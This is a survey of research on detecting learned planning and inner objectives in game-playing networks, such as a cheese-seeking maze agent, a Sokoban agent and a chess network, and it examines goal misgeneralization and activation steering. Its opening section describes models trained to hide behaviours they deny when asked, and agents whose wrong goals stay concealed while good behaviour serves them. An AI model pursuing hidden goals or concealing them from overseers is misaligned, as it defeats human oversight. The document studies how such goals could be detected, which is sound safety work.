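# Maze, Sokoban and chess networks with learned planning as test cases for detecting inner objectives

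## Why test detectors of hidden planning on game-playing networks?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights to improve the network's score on some measure, such as points won in a game. The designers choose the measure and the network's general layout, but not the computation that the weights end up performing, and often they do not know what that computation is. In recent years researchers have studied the computations inside networks that learned to solve mazes, push boxes around a warehouse or pick chess moves. Some of these networks work out future moves in advance, although nobody wrote a planning procedure into them.

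Game-playing networks with learned planning could be used to test detectors, meaning methods that take a network and report whether it plans or what goal it pursues. If a detector reports that an unfamiliar network plans toward some goal, nobody can tell from the report alone whether it is right, and watching the network act helps only a little. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent that fails at a task may lack the skill rather than the goal, and they add that the field has no established way of attributing goals to agents. An agent with the wrong goal may also behave well for as long as good behaviour serves that goal. Measuring how often a detector errs therefore requires running it on networks for which the answer has been found by other means. Such independent answers,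 called ground truth, are scarce. In their survey of methods for studying network internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list toy models with known mechanisms among the benchmarks the field still needs, and leave open whether explanations of a mechanism have an objective ground truth at all.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes activations (the numbers a network computes while it runs) from a coding model just before it starts a sub-task, and turns them into an English description of what the model will do next. Three tokens before the code began, the description matched at least a non-trivial part of that code about nine times in ten. The researchers could grade the tool because their prompts spelled out the sub-tasks and the model then visibly carried them out. This check isn't possible for a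 goal that no prompt states and that the model's behaviour has not yet revealed.

One remedy is to train hidden behaviours into models deliberately, so that researchers know what a detector should find. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, which it does not admit to when asked. But auditors' success varied greatly with the training technique, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with those that arise on their own. Game-playing networks provide cases that were not planted, since any planning they do arose from ordinary training. However, researchers had to discover whether and how these networks plan, and such findings are sometimes revised. Barez and colleagues recount how one team explained the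 way small networks compute group operations, a kind of abstract multiplication. A second team then argued that the explanation was incomplete, and a third showed that both accounts were incomplete.

### Mesa-optimizers and inner objectives

The standard statement of the worry about hidden goals is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights. The trained network is usually more like the bottle cap, but it could also run a search of its own, in which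 case the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta").

Training a network that plans involves two objectives. The training signal is the reward or set of labels used to adjust the weights. The inner objective is whatever the network's own planning works toward, and nobody specifies it. Training favours any inner objective that produces good scores on the training examples, and several may do so equally well.

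Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. An agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. Consider two candidate objectives:

$$O_{\text{door}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches a door, else } 0$$

$$O_{\text{red}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches something red, else } 0$$

The two objectives give the same score on every training maze, so no amount of training on those mazes can favour one over the other. They lead to different behaviour in new mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. An agent with the door objective walks to the blue door, while an agent with the red objective navigates just as skilfully but stops at a red object. The second agent's competence has carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal has not, which researchers now call goal misgeneralization.

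An agent can misgeneralize in this way without planning. A set of reflexes that steers toward red would behave the same way, at least in simple mazes. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the inner objective from the behavioural objective, which is the one an observer would infer from the agent's actions. Even a bottle cap has the trivial behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A detector that infers goals only from behaviour finds behavioural objectives, but doesn't establish whether anything inside the network uses them. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

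### Plans, planning, search and look-ahead

"Planning" covers several abilities, and some disputes about these networks are partly disputes about which one is meant.

A plan is a sequence of future actions that a network represents before taking them. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for saying that a network has a plan. Let $z_t$ be the network's internal state at time $t$, let $s_k$ be a situation that may arise at a later time $k$, and let $m$ be some simple model. The predictive condition is that $m(z_t, s_k)$ must match, accurately enough, the action $a_k$ that the agent later takes. The causal condition is that if researchers alter $z_t$ so that $m$ gives different actions, the agent must take those actions.

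In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning (training by reward) usually also required an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond. Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement because it would have ruled out in advance the networks they wanted to examine. Without it, whether an agent counts as planning depends largely on what counts as evaluation. They accepted as evidence cases in which the agent formed a bad plan and changed it before acting on it. Their definition also requires only that plans influence the agent's actions, not that they determine them. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025),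 a chess network's learned preferences can override the results of its own look-ahead.

Taufeeque and colleagues set an even stricter standard for search. The network must generate several possible plans, which may be partial, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value.

In a maze with a fork near the start, a network might always store a complete route along the right-hand wall before it moves, then follow it. If researchers edited the stored route, the network would follow the edited version. This network has a plan but does not search, because it never produces a second candidate route. If it also checked where the route leads, found a dead end and rewrote the last stretch, it would be evaluating consequences, and so planning by Bush and colleagues' definition. It would search in the stricter sense only if it held both a left-hand and a right-hand route,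 estimated the worth of each and picked the better one.

The difference between these definitions appears in studies of agents with the same design. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to a search that runs from both ends of a route at once, while Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that their agent had a plan but apparently did not search. Taufeeque and colleagues rightly expressed low confidence in the negative finding, because it rested largely on their failure to find a stored value for each plan.

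Look-ahead is the least demanding of the four. A network looks ahead if it represents and uses information about moves later than the next one, even if that information does not cover a whole sequence. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested for this ability by asking whether a chess network uses information about the square where a piece will land two moves later, counting each player's turn as one move. The experiments follow the single best line of play, so they do not show that the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) has since reported evidence that the same network considers several sequences.

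### Reading information out and changing it

To find a plan, researchers usually begin with a probe, a simple model trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. A linear probe learns a set of weights for each possible answer and picks the answer whose weighted sum of the activations is highest. The probe must be too weak to work out the answer on its own. Bush and colleagues used probes with only 160 parameters to predict a network's future moves, and compared them with probes trained on the raw game board. The probes on activations did far better, so the network had already predicted its future moves.

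Even a perfect probe leaves open whether the network uses what the probe finds. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a counterexample small enough to check by hand. A network receives three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$, and computes three internal values:

$$h_1 = i + j, \qquad h_2 = i + j + k, \qquad h_3 = k$$

The network's output is $h_2$. A probe on $h_1$ recovers $i + j$ without error, and a probe on $h_3$ recovers $k$. But the network does not first add $i$ and $j$ and then add $k$, because deleting $h_1$ and $h_3$ leaves the output unchanged.

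What probes can decode can also differ from what affects the output in larger networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing activations flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. In the late layers, probes could read the count from the activations corresponding to the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer.

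To test for use, researchers need an intervention: a deliberate change to activations or weights, together with a prediction of how behaviour will change. One kind is activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on a slightly different input. Another kind pushes activations along the direction that a probe has learned. If $h$ is the vector of activations and $p$ the probe's weights for "up", Taufeeque and colleagues replace $h$ with

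$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

which is the smallest change that raises the probe's reading for "up" to a chosen level $\alpha$. Then they check whether the agent's move changes to match.

On the Sokoban agent, the results differed between probes. A probe for the direction in which boxes will move scored 86.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Edits along that probe redirected the agent in 82.5% of cases in the most favourable version of the test, which tries each alternative direction and leaves out obvious blunders. A probe for the agent's own direction scored 72.3, but edits along it worked in only 20.7% of cases.

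Editing a network's stored route can have a weak effect even if the network uses that route. The researchers may have changed the wrong thing, or, as Barez and colleagues warn, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Later work on the same agent supports the first explanation. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identified individual channels, grids of activations aligned with the board, that hold the agent's future movements. Directly editing those channels redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases. The probes had spread their weight over channels that merely correlate with the plan. Strong edits carry the opposite risk, since a large $\alpha$ can make the agent act randomly.

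### Whether, how and what for

Whether a network plans, how it plans, and what its planning is for are separate questions. Researchers who can read and edit a network's plan know that it has one, but they learn little from this about how the network built it. Even a full account of the route-finding machinery in the red-door maze could leave the goal unknown, because the same machinery would serve either objective. Researchers may also find where a network represents the things it heads for without finding any plan to reach them. A network is partially known if some of these questions have been answered and others have not. The answers may also apply only to a limited range of cases, such as a selected set of chess positions.

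Three networks recur in this work, and each is partially known in a different way.

- The maze network, from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learned to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the top-right part of the maze, and it often heads for that corner when the cheese is elsewhere; Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied its goals from the inside.
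- The Sokoban network, a recurrent design called DRC, pushes boxes onto marked squares in a puzzle where one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.
- The chess network is the part of the engine Leela Chess Zero that maps a position to a probability for each legal move, and researchers study it without the engine's usual search program.

The maze and Sokoban networks learned from reward, whereas the chess network learned to match move preferences that a search program had produced. If the chess network looks ahead, that may be partly because it was trained to imitate a program that does.

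### The Sokoban agent as a model organism

In July 2024, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, California, released trained Sokoban agents and code with *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024). It invited others to study the agents as "model organisms" of planning, meaning systems kept for study because they show the property of interest. Biologists keep fruit flies for a similar reason: the flies show, in a convenient form, processes that matter in other animals. The long-term aim was to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals, and modify those goals or the planning behind them.

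The agent reproduces a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2019. It has about 1.3 million parameters, compared with 124 million for the language model GPT-2 small. It solves more levels when it gets extra time to compute before its first move, which hints at planning. At the time of the announcement, the case for planning rested on this kind of behaviour, and FAR.AI said the internal process remained mysterious. The extra time might equally have let the network extract richer features from the board, as a deeper network would, without planning.

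The group has since made a much stronger claim. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR conference, presents the agent as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. It gives the research aim as reliably telling whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* likewise concludes that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimizer must have both a search and an objective represented inside the network. There is good evidence that rival routes compete inside the agent. It is less clear that the quantity deciding the competition amounts to an objective, because the group reports that this quantity does not depend on a plan's length, even though the agent was penalized for every step in training.

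## What does the cheese-seeking maze network pursue, and does it plan?

In the maze task, a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and a piece of cheese lies somewhere in the corridors. At every step the network receives a small colour picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. It has no memory, so it computes each move from the current picture alone.

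Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen such networks, which differ in where the cheese could appear during training. For network $n$, the cheese lay on a random free square among the top-right $n \times n$ squares of the maze. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Mini and colleagues studied the $n = 5$ network in detail and the others briefly.

With $n = 1$ the cheese is always on the corner square, so "reach the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward in every training maze, like the doors and red objects in Hubinger and colleagues' example. With $n = 5$ the two goals can earn different rewards, because a mouse that stopped on the corner square would miss cheese three squares away. Going to the corner region does not by itself maximise reward, since the mouse still has to find the cheese there. Alex Turner, who supervised the study, makes this point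 in the comments under the forum post *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, which preceded the paper of the same name.

Training with $n = 5$ cannot distinguish a network that seeks the cheese wherever it lies from one that heads for the top right and then takes any cheese nearby. Both collect the cheese in training. Their behavior would differ only if the cheese were far from the corner, and no training maze placed it there.

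### Cheese or corner

To test whether the network had learned to go to the cheese or to the corner, Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They kept mazes with a "decision square", the fork where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the corner, and dropped those with the cheese in the region used in training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so a useful prediction method has to be more accurate than always guessing "cheese".

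A logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, reached 82.4% using three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square;
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

The mouse became less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. The model predicts the wrong outcome in about one maze in six, which is a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the mouse's moves are drawn at random from the network's probabilities.

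The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, whereas dropping either of the other two lowers it by less than a percentage point. The forum post shows one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another where it won't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

The apparent effect of straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is more curious, because the maze has walls and the number of steps determines how soon the mouse can eat. An agent that only sought a quick reward would go by steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse pursues the cheese when it is visually close. The evidence for this is thinner than for the corner effect because straight-line distance and step count from the fork are strongly correlated (0.886), and Mini and colleagues are more cautious about straight-line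 distance in their appendix.

The networks trained with other cheese regions gave similar results. Mini and colleagues fitted the same model to each network from $n = 3$ to $n = 15$, using about 550 mazes for each. All thirteen networks were less likely to reach cheese that was farther from the corner or more steps away. A greater straight-line distance from the fork lowered the chance in nine networks, had no effect in three and raised it in one. The networks with $n = 1$ and $n = 2$ did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Langosco and colleagues also found that a larger training region made the networks better at finding cheese in fully random mazes, but that they still used position as a stand-in for the cheese unless the region was quite large.

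### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found eleven whose positive values appear at the cheese's location and move with it.

To test whether the network uses these eleven channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the mouse. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere.

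The 40% counts any change in the most likely move, whether or not the new move leads toward the new location, so it doesn't measure how often steering succeeds. In many cases, moving the cheese shouldn't change the move at all, for instance when both locations are down the same branch. When the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. The 11% suggests that the channels carry something besides the cheese's location.

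In a second test, Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the network's move probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes and, as a control, repeated the measurement with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

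The cheese-tracking channels were the only ones where replacing the values had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed, which supports the claim that they encode that location. But replacing their values with ones from a maze with the cheese in the same place still caused about 70% as much disturbance as using values from a random maze. The team acknowledged that these results were weaker than the hypothesis predicts. It suggested that the eleven channels may be unusually influential, and that averaging over a whole maze can hide large changes at a few important squares.

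### Steering the mouse with one number

In the best-known experiment, Mini and colleagues changed a single activation. They picked a square in the maze, set the corresponding cell in channel 55 (one of the eleven) to +5.5 and let the network finish its computation. The mouse often walked toward the chosen square and ignored the real cheese. The team had tuned the value by hand on one maze, and it worked in others, though not everywhere.

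To measure how well such edits work, the paper uses a normalized path probability. Let $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_t$ be the shortest path from the start to the chosen square, and let $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct move at each square on the way. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t}$$

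Taking the $t$-th root keeps long paths from scoring lower just because they are long. If the network gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 whether the path has five steps or fifty. The score is therefore not the chance of arriving. On a ten-step path that scores 0.695, the mouse has less than a 3% chance of reaching the end without a wrong move or pause, though it may still get there after hesitating or turning back.

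With the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes. Editing all eleven channels at once, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised the average to 0.695. Scores were lower for squares further from the path between the start and the top-right corner. Edits still raised the score at those squares, but the unedited network's score was lower there to begin with.

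Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any of the edits. Real cheese changes the picture, so it can affect every part of the network that responds to cheese, while an edit directly changes only the channels the researchers know about. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further cheese-seeking circuits they did not find. This is likely, but the edits may also imitate real cheese poorly. Even within the eleven channels, one large number in an otherwise unchanged grid differs from the pattern real cheese produces. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by copying those channels in full from a run with cheese on the chosen square and scoring the resulting path.

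Two other experiments also suggest redundancy. The forum post reports that setting channel 55 to zero reliably weakened cheese-seeking, but only slightly. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a July 2023 post on the same network, describes zeroing 16 channels near the end of the network that seemed important for choosing a direction. Many of the move probabilities changed, but in the maze shown the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The post cautions that zero is an unnatural value for some of those channels.

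### Several goals, or a set of heuristics?

Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals, each active only in some situations. They started from shard theory, the hypothesis that training by reward produces a collection of situation-dependent influences ("shards") rather than one fixed objective. A rival description is that the network has no goal, only habits of drifting up and right, following corridors, and turning toward nearby cheese.

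Considerable evidence supports the habits reading. According to the forum post, the network's behaviour isn't a simple mixture of "get the cheese" and "go to the corner", and in some mazes without cheese the mouse settles well short of the corner. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) tested the network in 15 × 15 mazes with no walls. Without cheese, the mouse moved toward the top right only near the edges, and its preferred moves in the middle followed no clear direction. Adding cheese changed the mouse's moves near the cheese but hardly affected them further away. The network still encoded the presence of distant cheese, since probes could detect whether there was cheese from the activations at every layer tested, with accuracy dropping to about 90% only at the final output. However, mazes without walls are very unlike the training mazes, so the mouse's moves in the middle may lack direction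 because the setting is unfamiliar, not because the network has no corner goal.

The July 2023 post proposes a mechanism that fits either description. In the last convolutional layer, many channels push the mouse in a particular direction. In mazes like those in training, strong activity in channel 121 reliably indicates that the way to the cheese leads up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of the mazes where the channel was strongly active, but the cheese was usually not that way. Over 1,000 mazes, altering this one channel raised the share in which the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%. The author hypothesizes that the last layers add up all the pushes, some toward the cheese and some toward the corner, and that the mouse follows the larger total. A commenter pointed out that this is more or less what shard theory describes, but it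 could equally be described as a set of competing habits.

The steering experiments count against the simplest version of the habits reading. A general drift up and right cannot explain why changing one number sends the mouse down particular corridors to a square with no cheese. Something in the later layers turns a location into moves that lead there, at least for locations near the usual route.

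A commenter on the forum post objected that channel 55 may encode only the network's belief about where the cheese is, not a goal. In the same way, altering a driver's map changes where the driver goes without changing what the driver wants. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse toward the cheese's location, which on this view includes channel 55. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for working out what a network pursues, because editing a belief and editing a goal can make the mouse take the same path.

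The group's other experiments fit the belief reading fairly well. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations without cheese in the maze from its activations with cheese, with the mouse at its starting square. Subtracting this vector at every later step made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork, but adding it had no effect. Subtracting the same vector also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. These results would be expected if the subtraction hides the cheese from the rest of the network, and if the network already detects the cheese so well that a stronger signal makes no difference. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese had different effects.

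Turner also made a vector for the corner from the difference between a maze with an open path further into the top right and the original maze. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner more strongly, and this could be combined with subtracting the cheese vector. Subtracting the corner vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner. The group suggests that the network represents how much priority to give the corner, but nobody has located that quantity in particular channels, as the group did for the cheese.

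Langosco and colleagues have a formal way of asking whether behaviour is goal-directed. Given a trajectory $\tau$ (the record of where an agent went), they compare two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

$R$ ranges over possible reward functions, $d$ ranges over "devices" that follow fixed rules without optimizing anything, and each $\eta$ gives prior weights. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average. In a small grid world, a policy that kept returning to the goal's old position was rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999, while one that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere was rated at 0.067. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. Like any purely behavioural test, it would also classify a collection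 of habits as goal-directed if they reliably brought the mouse to the corner.

The mazes make the question harder to settle. A good sign that an agent has a goal is that it finds another way to the same place when its usual way is blocked. These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and blocking it makes the destination unreachable. On present evidence, "several context-dependent goals" usefully summarizes what the mouse does. There is firmer support for the narrower finding that the cheese's location is represented in several places inside the network and that this representation influences where the mouse goes.

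### Has anyone shown that it plans?

The network has not been shown to plan. Nobody has tested it against Taufeeque and colleagues' two conditions for a plan, which concern reading out later moves and changing them. Mini and colleagues changed where the mouse was heading and left the route to the network. Their edits show that the later layers can turn a location into a suitable next move, which a network might do without representing any of the moves after that. In the forum post, the team acknowledges that it did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses the eleven channels. Langosco and colleagues state that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization.

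Some evidence suggests that the network relies on more than simple reflexes. At a fork, the right choice can depend on where a corridor leads many squares later. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) placed the mouse at a fork where one path went up and the other went left, on the route to the top-right corner. The network gave "left" a probability of 96%, which a fixed preference for going up or right would not explain. The more distant layout seems to affect the decision, though this result comes from a single maze.

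Trim and Grayston also noticed what might be the beginning of a flood fill in an early layer. A flood fill spreads a label from square to square along open corridors until it covers every square it can reach. In their coloured maps of the activations, a pattern for "mouse goes right" seemed to spread along one corridor and a pattern for "mouse goes up" along another. Such labels would amount to a plan if they met the same two conditions, but Trim and Grayston did not test this. They call the patterns fuzzy and say they do not fully understand the layer.

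One experiment tested whether the mouse follows a simple two-stage strategy of going to the corner first and then to the cheese. With the mouse in the corner and the cheese to its left, the network gave "down" a probability of about 51% and "left" less than 10%, so the corner was apparently not a stop on the way to the cheese.

There is little other work on this network, and none of it looks for plans. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023), listed under Turner's username, collects four of the group's forum posts, which cover a set of advance predictions, the main study, the corner vector and the statistics of the mouse's choices. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* trained probes that read the distance between mouse and cheese very accurately from the middle of the network onward. It did not train probes to read future moves or run interventions on what it found. *Mitigating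 Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the task with fixed-size mazes and walls placed differently, so its results concern other networks.

A commenter on the original forum post proposed a way to find where planning might start. If the early layers only decode the picture, subtracting the cheese vector there should have the same effect as removing the cheese. The first layer where the effects differ would be where the network has begun to work out its moves. The idea is worth trying, but it would find the start of any processing that combines the cheese with the mouse's position, including a reflex.

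A more direct test would probe the network for the mouse's future moves, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. Researchers would then edit the predicted route without changing the represented cheese location, and see whether the mouse follows the edited route. Unlike maze solvers trained on solution paths, this network was never shown a route to copy, so any plan found this way would have come from training on reward alone.

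## Which other maze solvers have a known algorithm?

Researchers have partly worked out how several other maze networks find their routes. These networks learned from example mazes paired with the correct route to output, whereas the cheese network learned from reward.

The clearest case is a recurrent network that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained on small mazes to see whether it could solve large ones. Its input is a picture with black walls, white corridors, and a red and a green square for the two endpoints. Its output is a picture of the same size with the route in white and everything else in black. For a picture of $N$ pixels, training minimizes

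$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i(y_i)$$

where $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct colour of pixel $i$.

The core of the network is one block of convolutional layers that runs repeatedly and receives the original picture each time. Each iteration can carry information only a few squares, so larger mazes need more iterations. During training, the network ran for a random number of iterations and then had to reach the solution within a random number of further ones. This discouraged it from learning steps that work only at a particular iteration. The training mazes measured 9 × 9 squares, counting walls. The trained network solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes and, with more iterations, 74% of 201 × 201 mazes.

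### Filling in dead ends

In February 2023 a researcher at FAR.AI, who wanted examples of mesa-optimizers to study, trained this network on 9 × 9 mazes and ran it on a 33 × 33 maze. Plots of the output over 40 iterations suggested roughly this procedure:

- Mark the two endpoints as on the route, and mark every dead end (a white square with walls on three sides) as off the route.
- Spread both marks along the corridors, a little further at each iteration.
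- At a junction, wait until all but one of the corridors have marks. If they are all "off", mark the junction "off" and carry on. If any is "on", mark it "on" and carry on.

The researcher later recognized this as a standard maze-solving method called dead-end filling. In its textbook form, the method repeatedly fills in any square that has only one open neighbour, except the endpoints. Here is a small maze with start S and goal G, in which lines join neighbouring squares that have no wall between them:

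```
S --- a --- b --- c --- G
            |
            d --- e
            |
            f
```

In the first round, e and f each have one open neighbour, so the method fills both. That leaves d with only b as an open neighbour, so the method fills d in the second round. In the third round, b still has two open neighbours, a and c, and nothing is left to fill. The remaining squares, S, a, b, c and G, form the route. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that this works in every maze without loops, because side branches shrink from their tips until they vanish.

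The three rules above are only a sketch of what the network does. Taken literally, they would sometimes give the wrong answer. If the "on" marks from S and G met at b before a long side branch had filled, they would spread into the branch. The textbook method avoids this because it spreads only "off" marks.

The researcher judged that the network is technically a learned optimizer, since it can connect any two points, but that its range of goals is too narrow for it to be much use in studying more capable mesa-optimizers. Even calling it an optimizer is generous, because a maze without loops has only one route between two points, which leaves no alternatives to compare, and dead-end filling never estimates the value of anything.

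### Where the network stops following the method

One set of plots is weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They compared the output of Bansal and colleagues' original network with that of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The outputs were identical for 98.8% of the mazes.

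The network also matches dead-end filling on wrong answers, which makes the agreement more convincing. Opening the wall between c and e in the small maze connects squares b, c, e and d in a loop. Dead-end filling removes f and then stops, because every other square has at least two open neighbours. Its answer therefore contains the whole loop instead of the shortest route. The network makes the same mistake, and running it for more than 30 iterations doesn't help. A network that merely happened to get easy mazes right wouldn't be expected to fail in this way.

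But the training mazes always started at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starts with several exits, the network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling solves these mazes without difficulty. Accuracy fell further the more exits the start had. The researchers found no pattern in the errors, some of which were a pixel or two and others large missing stretches of the route. With a dead-end start and 3,000 iterations, the network solved every test maze up to 99 × 99, so size alone was not the problem. Dead-end filling therefore describes the network well only on mazes that start at a dead end.

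Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain the failures on loops. In the training mazes, the squares on the shortest route are the same ones that remain after dead-end filling, much as doors and red objects coincided in Hubinger and colleagues' example. In mazes with loops, the two sets differ, and the network's output matches the squares that remain after dead-end filling. The comparison is useful, but a flawed procedure explains the errors just as well as a different goal does.

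Training on mazes with loops, made by opening each wall with a probability of just 1%, sharply raised overall accuracy. But the retrained networks scaled less well to larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could not match them to any known method.

### Climbing back from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) give a more detailed account of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. Transformers process a sequence of tokens (words or symbols), and their attention heads copy information from one position in the sequence to another. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 random trees, which are branching diagrams, each with 16 points, or nodes. A maze without loops is also a tree. The input lists a tree's connections in shuffled order, then a goal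 and the root, and the model learned to output the path from root to goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

The model works backward from the goal. Its first layer labels each node with the name of the node above it and copies the goal into the current position. Each later layer can then look up the node above the one the previous layer reached. In the small maze, with S as the root and the path so far ending at b, the model must choose between c and d. Layer 2 looks up the node above G and finds c. Layer 3 looks up the node above c and finds b, where the path ends, so the next step is c.

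Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by replacing an attention head's output with its output on a different tree. If the head in layer $\ell$ only supplies the node $\ell - 1$ steps above the goal, the swap should not reduce performance when both trees have the same node in that position. The model kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five steps.

Six layers allow a climb of only five steps. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these pieces of the path at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them in its last layers. Overwriting those positions made no difference when the goal was up to four steps away, very little at five, and a great deal beyond that. When the parallel climbs aren't enough either, the model favours neighbouring nodes that are not dead ends. The analysis covers only inputs that list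 the connections from the bottom of the tree upward, although the model trained on shuffled lists.

The model looks ahead, since it works out later steps of the path before it writes the next one, but it does not search in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense. Each node has only one parent, so the climb from the goal to the root offers no alternatives to evaluate. The model has to do this climb internally because it must write the answer from root to goal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves by construction that a single layer is enough to write the path one step at a time if the answer may run from goal to root instead.

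### Transformers that build a map

Other transformers learned from mazes written as text, with a list of open connections followed by the endpoints and the route. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe could reconstruct the entire maze from the activations at a single token, so the model had combined the listed connections into something like a map.

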